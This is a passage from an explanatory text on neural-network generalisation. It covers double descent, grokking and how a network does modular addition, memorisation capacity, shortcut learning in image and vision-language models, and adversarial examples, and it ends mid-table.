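Belkin and colleagues trained models with increasing numbers of parameters on handwritten digits and plotted the error on new digits. At first the curve has the textbook U shape. Error falls as the model becomes able to express the pattern, then rises as it begins to fit accidents of the sample. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Beyond that point the error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent.

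One of their networks had a single hidden layer and was trained on 4,000 digits. It had to match ten output values for each digit, 40,000 in all, so the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. A simpler kind of model, with 10,000 adjustable coefficients and trained on 10,000 digits, fit its training data perfectly at the threshold but made useless predictions.

At the threshold there is roughly one exact fit, and it has to bend sharply to reach every mislabelled or odd example. A much larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find a fit with small weights, which gives a smoother curve. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with ten points on a graph. Models with 40 and 4,000 random ReLU features both passed through all ten, but the larger model's curve was visibly smoother.

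In linear regression the peak can be calculated. Let γ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. For large samples with independent, equally scaled inputs, and choosing the smallest weights when several exact fits exist, noise adds an error of

$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for }\gamma<1,\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for }\gamma>1.$$

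With half as many parameters as examples, this comes to σ². It rises to 9σ² at γ = 0.9 and 10σ² at γ = 1.1, then falls to σ² at γ = 2 and σ²/9 at γ = 10. Noise also matters in real networks. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong, and the peak grew with the share of wrong labels.

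Double descent removes the old reason for treating an exact fit to the training data as a sign of failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean larger models always generalise better. Belkin and colleagues also found the effect in random forests, which average many decision trees, so it isn't specific to neural networks. A model that fits a smooth curve to its data may still rely on the wrong features.

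### Grokking

With arithmetic, researchers can write down the correct rule and compare it with what a network has learned, which nobody can do with photographs. In arithmetic modulo *p*, numbers wrap around to 0 after *p* − 1, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000 steps, but its test accuracy was close to perfect by about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

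The networks did not generalise on every operation. With *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they memorised their training examples but never generalised to the rest of the table within the available training time, even when the examples covered 95% of it.

Grokking is also less common outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a somewhat unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker.

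### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a grokking network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon fitted those, and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They concluded that the finished network adds by means of waves:

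1. The network turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. The frequency *w* is a multiple of 2π/*p*, so each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. It combines the pairs into the wave values for the sum:
$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score
$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$
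4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo *p*.

For 8 + 7 modulo 12, with *w* = 30°, the number 8 becomes the angle 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 7 becomes 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The score of each answer *c* is then sin(30° × *c*). This is 1 for *c* = 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, so the network would answer 3.

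The neighbouring answers score almost as high as the right one, and modulo 113 they would score 0.998. Adding waves of other frequencies separates them from the right answer. If we add a second wave with *w* = 150° to the example, the right answer, 3, scores 2 in total, its neighbours score 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, score 1. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. With equal weights, these give the right answer a score of 5 and its neighbours about −2.

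Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the waves found in its weights by removing parts of its output and internal activity. Its error rose substantially when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. When they instead deleted the ten directions in its internal activity that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

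They could then look for the waves at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the wave method gradually formed, although test accuracy barely changed. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only then. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks did not grok.

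### What later studies changed

Step 2 requires multiplying waves, and researchers have revised the account of how networks do it. A 2023 study distinguished two methods, a "Clock" that adds the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues described, and a "Pizza" that averages the two points on the circle. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared networks that supposedly used each method and found almost identical internal geometry. Both kinds of network start by adding the points. The Clock method is possible in theory, but networks do not learn it in practice.

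In the example, the point midway between 7 and 8 o'clock lies at 7.5, and doubling its angle gives 15, which is 3 o'clock. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a two-layer network can do the doubling. Suppose a unit receives cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ), where the offset φ differs between units, and squares it. The result includes

$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\varphi)=\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a-b)).$$

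The first term is the wave of the sum, with a doubled offset. In the trained networks, the output weights had the same doubled offset, so they picked out this term. The second term depends on the difference between the numbers and is noise, but it cancels when the network adds up many units, because their offsets are spread evenly around the circle. The proof by He and colleagues uses units that square their input, and they found the same pattern in experiments with ReLUs. A unit's final frequency depends on its random starting weights.

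*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method more abstractly. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network outputs the one that the groups share. In networks with trainable input codes or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a quite different kind of system, a network that produces its answers as images.

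These corrections change how the network carries out step 2, but the circles and the peak at the right answer remain. It is less clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent won't necessarily arrive at waves just because a network can add with them, and looks for the reason in the statistics of the training data.

### Lookup tables and rules

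The modular-addition network lets us say more exactly what memorising is. Freeborn uses the principle of minimum description length, which compares the number of bits needed to write data down in different ways. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D),$$

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis, *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and *L*(*D*) is the length of the plain list.

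A full table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total. The table for modulo 1,009 takes more than 10 million bits. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder" grows by only three bits, because only the modulus changes. On this definition, a system memorises to the extent that its description grows with the number of examples instead of with the complexity of the pattern behind them.

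The definition is harder to apply to a network, because the size of its file reveals little about how much information it has stored. Nanda and colleagues' network had over 200,000 parameters, enough to store the whole table. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, therefore measured how much their small transformers could store by training them on random labels. They found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. By their count, half of the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits, so storing it should take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that mastered both halves of the table were slightly smaller than that. The margin is narrow and the capacity is an estimate, but the result suggests that training found something more compact than the list of answers.

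Song and Ye also found that a network with room to memorise doesn't always do so before it generalises. Networks somewhat above the 55,000 mark still generalised without delay. Grokking occurred consistently only in larger networks, starting at roughly the size where fitting random labels becomes as quick as learning to divide.

### Passages that language models store

A language model can both memorise and generalise. To measure memorisation alone, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, in *How much do language models memorize?* The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text stored details of particular passages until this capacity was full. With still more text, they stored fewer such details and relied more on general patterns.

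If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, about 500 tokens for each bit it can store, so the model can't be a copy of its training text.

A language model may still contain copies of parts of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in steps of ten characters, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand. To reach that threshold, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%, which almost never happens with text that it hasn't stored.

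Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. It reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) examines word-for-word recall of books in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which refuse to give long excerpts when users ask for them directly.

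A correct output doesn't always mean that a model has stored a passage. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it might have seen in training or calculated. They therefore count information about a passage as memorised only if a good general model of the same kind of text would not supply it. By that measure, a long, exact stretch of a novel is clear evidence of storage in a way that a correct sum is not.

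### Why generalising is not enough

Together these experiments rule out the idea that successful networks only store their examples. They provide much less evidence about whether networks rely on superficial cues. A shortcut like those Freeborn describes, such as labelling photographs by their background, is far shorter than a list of 50,000 labels and can also do well on new photographs from the same source.

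For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could test the network on every pair of numbers left out of training and then work out its method from the weights. CIFAR-10's test photographs are a small sample from the same collection as the training photographs, so a score of 86% on them doesn't show whether the network recognises a frog by its shape or by the leaves around it.

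## Image tests in which the usual cues are changed

To find out whether a network recognises a frog by its shape or by the leaves around it, researchers can photograph the frog somewhere else. A network that relied on the leaves will fail. Much of the evidence for the cue claim comes from shifted tests like this, in which researchers remove a feature that used to go with the right answer or pair it with a wrong one.

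### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. Its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated category, because it had learned where the objects appeared but nothing usable about what they looked like.

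At least three rules fit the training pictures. One can go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into four classes, each of which contains the next:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones such as "call it a star if there is a white pixel".
2. Rules that get the training pictures right. A lookup table is in this class.
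3. Rules that also pass a same-source test. Position and pixel-counting both do.
4. The intended rule, here shape, which passes shifted tests as well.

A shortcut is a rule in the third class but not the fourth. A test with images from the same source as the training data can't detect one, and a shifted test detects only shortcuts that rely on the cues it changes. For example, varying the sizes at random would expose a network that counts white pixels but not one that relies on position.

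Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what somebody intended the network to learn. If the task had been to sort the pictures by position, shape would have been the shortcut. The cue a network learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture, which would have kept it from using position here.

### Cows on beaches and animals at new sites

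The best-known shortcut in real photographs is using grass to recognize cows. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs. The tagger labeled cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, its closest label was "mammal".

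Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test, since three photographs and one product are weak evidence. They used pictures from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals, in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites. The error rate was 19% at the old sites and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar.

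Scenery may not be the only reason the network did worse at new sites. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to the animal, the error still more than doubled, from 8% at the old sites to 20% at the new ones. The crops contain a little scenery, but the light, the camera and the viewing angle also differ between sites. A drop on a shifted test shows that a network depended on something that changed, but finding out what takes further experiments.

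### A pneumonia classifier and three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did those further experiments for chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their 158,323 scans came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% from each of the other two sources.

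A network trained on combined scans from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The score is the probability that the network rates a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Knowing which hospital a scan came from helps a great deal in the first of these tests. Over 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, without using the X-rays, scores 0.861.

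Zech and colleagues trained a second network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, but most regions of a typical NIH scan were enough by themselves to identify where it came from.

To test whether the pneumonia classifier used such clues, Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

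| Pneumonia rate in the training data | Score on new scans from the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on hospitals it had trained on and the worse it did on a new one. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, because the researchers changed the cue and little else. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia.

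Geirhos and colleagues describe the case as one network that learned to identify hospitals "without learning much about pneumonia at all". This merges the two networks and overstates the failure. The jointly trained classifier still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone, which all came from the same hospital. Differences between departments may explain some of that score, but it also scored 0.815 in Indiana, far above chance. It had probably learned something about both pneumonia and hospitals, and both raised its score on the same-source test.

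### Shape against texture

In the X-rays, the two sources of information usually agreed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created images in which shape and texture conflicted for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

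They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories, starting only from pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Human observers saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them there was no right answer. The researchers counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture, ignored all others, and calculated

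$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, for example, classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

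Part of the reason is that labelling the pictures in ImageNet, the photo collection they had trained on, hardly requires shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures, compared with 93% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The small-patch network reached only 10% on this version. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photos.

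### The re-examination of texture bias

The 2018 result became a standard example of how networks process images differently from people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the design. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of shape. They filled the background, so the texture category took up more of the picture than the shape category. People responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

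Burgert and colleagues also argued that putting cues in conflict measures the wrong thing, because one cue can win by being more conspicuous even if the network would do well without it. They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. Nine squares break up the outline of an object, and 36 also break up its parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names instead of the icons.

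| Share of normal accuracy kept | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

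The standard ResNet50 did fairly well without much of the texture but very badly when the parts of objects were broken up. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The networks in the second and third rows have the same architecture, so training accounts for most of the weakness. Networks they trained on satellite and aerial images did rely heavily on texture, as one might expect when the categories are things like fields and housing.

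The comparison between columns is not very reliable because the two alterations weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the image as 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the two at equal strength. They used a fixed set of simple image statistics to measure how much each alteration reduced the differences between the 16 categories. When the reduction was equal, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from altering texture than from altering shape.

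The study by Jiang and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. They weakened texture by blurring the images, which also softens outlines, and disrupted shape by warping the images instead of shuffling squares. Their measure of damage also depends on the choice of image statistics.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the cue-conflict pictures. In a study with 88 people, participants often disagreed about which texture they were looking at, and their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The shape-bias ratio also does not show how often a network recognises anything. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in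 only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With cleaner pictures and a different measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which amounts to no preference.

On those particular pictures, the networks mostly followed texture where people followed shape, and nobody disputes that. But convolutional networks are not texture-biased by nature, because the same architecture can favor either texture or shape depending on its training. It is still unclear whether ImageNet networks rely more on texture or on shape in ordinary recognition, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers remove each of them. It is much clearer that the older networks depended on small local details more than people do. These details can be texture, such as a patch of fur, or part of a shape, such as a piece of an ear, and the small-patch network shows how well a network can classify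 ImageNet images using only such details.

### Why training finds shortcuts

A shortcut needs a cue in the training data that predicts the answer. Such cues often occur naturally, as grass does in photographs of cows. Collecting more photographs in the same way doesn't remove the cue, because most of the new cows will be on grass too. A classifier also only has to separate the categories it is given, so it can use any cue that does this, without representing everything that makes something a cow.

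A network can learn the cue instead of the intended feature even when both are available, partly because gradient descent tends to learn simple functions first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this happens in a case simple enough to analyse completely. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent on small random batches of examples.

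Each example is a row of *d* digits, all +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two digits differ and −1 if they are the same:

$$y=-x_1x_2.$$

This is the XOR, or "exclusive or", function. Neither digit is any use without the other. The positions of the stars and moons had the same structure, because knowing only that an object is at the top, or only that it is on the left, doesn't help. The third digit is the spurious cue, which equals the right answer in all but a small fraction λ of the examples. The remaining digits are noise.

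At the start of training, the weight on a digit gets consistent updates if the digit correlates with the answer. The average of $y x_3$ is 1 − 2λ, which is 0.98 if the cue fails once in a hundred examples, while the averages of $y x_1$ and $y x_2$ are zero. A unit's first weight gets a useful update only to the extent that the unit already has some weight on the second digit, so the network is slow to start learning the XOR. The weight on the cue grows exponentially.

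The cue then holds the XOR back. Let *m* be the margin, a number that is larger the more strongly the network favours the right answer. With the usual loss function for two categories, an example pushes on the network's output in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.007 when *m* is 5. Once the cue alone gives large margins, most examples have almost no further effect on the weights, even though they all also contain the XOR pattern. The examples where the cue is wrong still have a large effect individually, but there are too few of them.

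LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to 0% where it is wrong. This happens with an amount of training data that would be enough to learn the XOR without the cue.

The theorem covers a two-layer network and a nearly perfect cue, since λ has to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. Preliminary evidence suggests that if the cue fails in a fixed share of cases, the network eventually learns the XOR and retains what it learned about the cue, with some units for each. In that case the cue may only delay learning of the real signal.

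In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) added cues to photographs, such as a faint digit in the corner of each one. They trained pairs of image networks that shared some layers, so that certain layers learned from the altered pictures and others from clean ones, and used these to work out how much of the lost accuracy came from each part of the network. Early layers lowered accuracy mainly by picking up the cue, and later layers mainly by losing features that would have worked on clean pictures. No single block of layers was responsible, so there is no obvious part of the network to change to remove a shortcut.

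### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in words. They know far more than an ImageNet classifier, and this knowledge can become a shortcut. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were right on every unedited picture but on only 17% of the questions about edited ones. About three-quarters of their answers about the edited pictures would have been correct for the normal version, such as four legs for a dog. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar surroundings were part of what led the models to the usual answer.

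The effect was smaller but still large in *CounterCount*, where Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of pictures. Accuracy fell from 92% on normal pictures to 50% on ones with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. People scored 99% on the normal pictures and 98% on the unusual ones. The models' internal activity contained some of the evidence for the right answer, but the models used it too little.

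Models can also answer many questions on image tests correctly without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described details of pictures that didn't exist. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark.

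These results are mainly a problem for the benchmarks, because they mean that a high score is poor evidence that a model can interpret images. They are weaker evidence about the models themselves, since the 70–80% includes whatever a model would get by chance on multiple-choice questions, and a model that can answer without a picture may still use one when it is provided.

The cause resembles the mechanism in the XOR proof. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that when the question nearly determines the answer, a model that does not use the picture has almost the lowest possible training loss. The part of the model that handles text starts out close to its best performance, so little error is left for the visual part to learn from. The benefit of having the picture ranges from 1 to 77 percentage points across the study's ten domains.

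Increasing model size doesn't reliably prevent the older kind of shortcut either. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models of the same general type as CLIP. One task was to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where a pickup truck might stand on a city street next to a traffic light. They scored each model on the combination of car, background and object where its accuracy was lowest. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.05 with this score. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with this score, and the quality of the data also mattered a lot. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79%, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54%, barely better than guessing between the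 two possible answers.

### Whether a failure shows that the concept is missing

Critics often conclude from such failures that the network never learned the concept. They are right about the stars and moons test, because a network with any working rule for shape would have beaten chance. The inference is weaker when a network does worse on a shifted test but still scores well above chance, as the pneumonia classifier did in Indiana. That classifier had partly learned the right signal but also relied on a wrong one, which is close to what Freeborn calls fractured understanding.

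A wrong answer also doesn't show that the network lacks the relevant information. Gavrikov and colleagues found traces of the right count inside models that gave the wrong one. Altering an image can also make the task harder for people. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into 36 squares and shuffled them, people lost about a quarter of their accuracy, so a network's loss on that test is informative only when compared with theirs.

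Defenders of the networks reply that the training data never singled out the intended rule. In the star-and-moon pictures, shape and position predicted the category equally well. People choose shape because they have spent their lives watching objects move without turning into other objects, and the network had no such experience. Defenders add that animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's recollection of rats in a maze that seemed to tell colours apart surprisingly well, until the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. A student who memorises a chapter can also do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who tried to understand it.

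This is a good defence against the charge that the network learned badly, but it doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Once the experimenters had controlled for smell, nobody still credited the rats with good colour vision. Geirhos and colleagues likewise advise against crediting networks with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result.

The reply also isn't always true. In the XOR problem, the data do single out the intended rule, because the XOR fits every example and the cue fits only some of them. The network still relies on the cue. Likewise, about two-thirds of the Mount Sinai scans showed no pneumonia, so the hospital predicted pneumonia only imperfectly. In such cases, the training method is at fault as well as the data.

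Neither side can draw a conclusion about neural networks in general from these tests. ResNet-50 switched from relying on texture to relying on shape when its training images changed, so a shortcut found in one trained network is weak evidence about what networks of that kind can learn.

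## Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks failed on pictures that looked ordinary. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network's answer changed. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network errs while a person still sees the original content. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, and a network confidently classified it as a gibbon. When amplified, the added pattern looks like coloured static.

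### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation, which Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, calls the linear-behaviour hypothesis. Take a classifier that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers "gibbon" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective way to raise the score is to increase every input that has a positive weight and decrease every input that has a negative one:

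$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i))=\sum_i w_i x_i+\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 1,000 inputs, weights that average 0.1 in absolute value and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so nobody would notice it. But changing every input by that much can turn a score of −0.5 into 0.5, which reverses the answer.

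Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 at each of 1,000 inputs typically shifts the score by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still fail on adversarial ones.

A ReLU network is linear only within each of its flat pieces, so the same calculation works there. The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters. The slopes change whenever the picture crosses into a neighbouring piece, so the usual attack takes many small steps. After each step, the attacker trims any change that exceeds the limit.

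This explains how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, or what those weights respond to.

### Why critics see a missing concept

Critics of deep learning take these errors as proof that the network never learned the concept. Somebody who knows what a panda is may fail to recognise one hidden by fog or bamboo, but faint static leaves the ears, eye patches and outline visible, so a network that relied on them would still answer "panda". The usual excuses for failing a shifted test don't apply either, since the altered picture is no harder for people and shows nothing unfamiliar. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, write that adversarial examples reveal "fundamental differences" between how networks and people work.

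The argument is strongest if the static is meaningless. Many researchers assumed it was, and treated adversarial examples as quirks of high-dimensional spaces or accidents of the training sample. But an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training pictures, which is surprising if each network has its own accidental flaws.

### Robust and non-robust features

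Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the static contains patterns that really do predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

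$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho,\quad \rho>0.$$

It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any γ of zero or more. It helps classify natural pictures, but an attacker can reverse it.

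For example, suppose pictures of planes and dogs differ in two ways. A patch at the top is 0.2 brighter than mid-grey for planes and 0.2 darker for dogs, except in 5% of pictures, where this is reversed. Each of 1,000 other pixels is on average only 0.005 brighter than mid-grey for planes and 0.005 darker for dogs, with added independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.01.

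- The patch has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The attack reduces this to 0.85, so the patch is a robust feature.
- The sum of the 1,000 pixels is right in over 99.9% of pictures and has a usefulness of 0.95. The attack moves each pixel by twice the size of its hint, and the usefulness becomes −0.95.

A person would notice only the patch, but training that rewards only accuracy favours the sum because it is right more often. The usual training objective does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

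Adversarial training does distinguish them. At each step, it finds the worst permitted change to each training picture and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

*L* is the error that training tries to reduce. In the example, this would teach a network to rely on the patch.

### Two altered training sets

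To test whether real photographs contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. One was a "robustified" set, meant to contain only robust features. For each training picture, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until both produced nearly the same activity in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Features that the robust network didn't use came from the unrelated picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

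A new network trained on this set in the usual way classified ordinary test pictures well and resisted some attacks. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set in the same way from a standard network. A network trained on that set was accurate but barely resisted attacks. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, limiting how far an attacker could change each colour value.

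| How the network was trained | No attack | Changes up to 3/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
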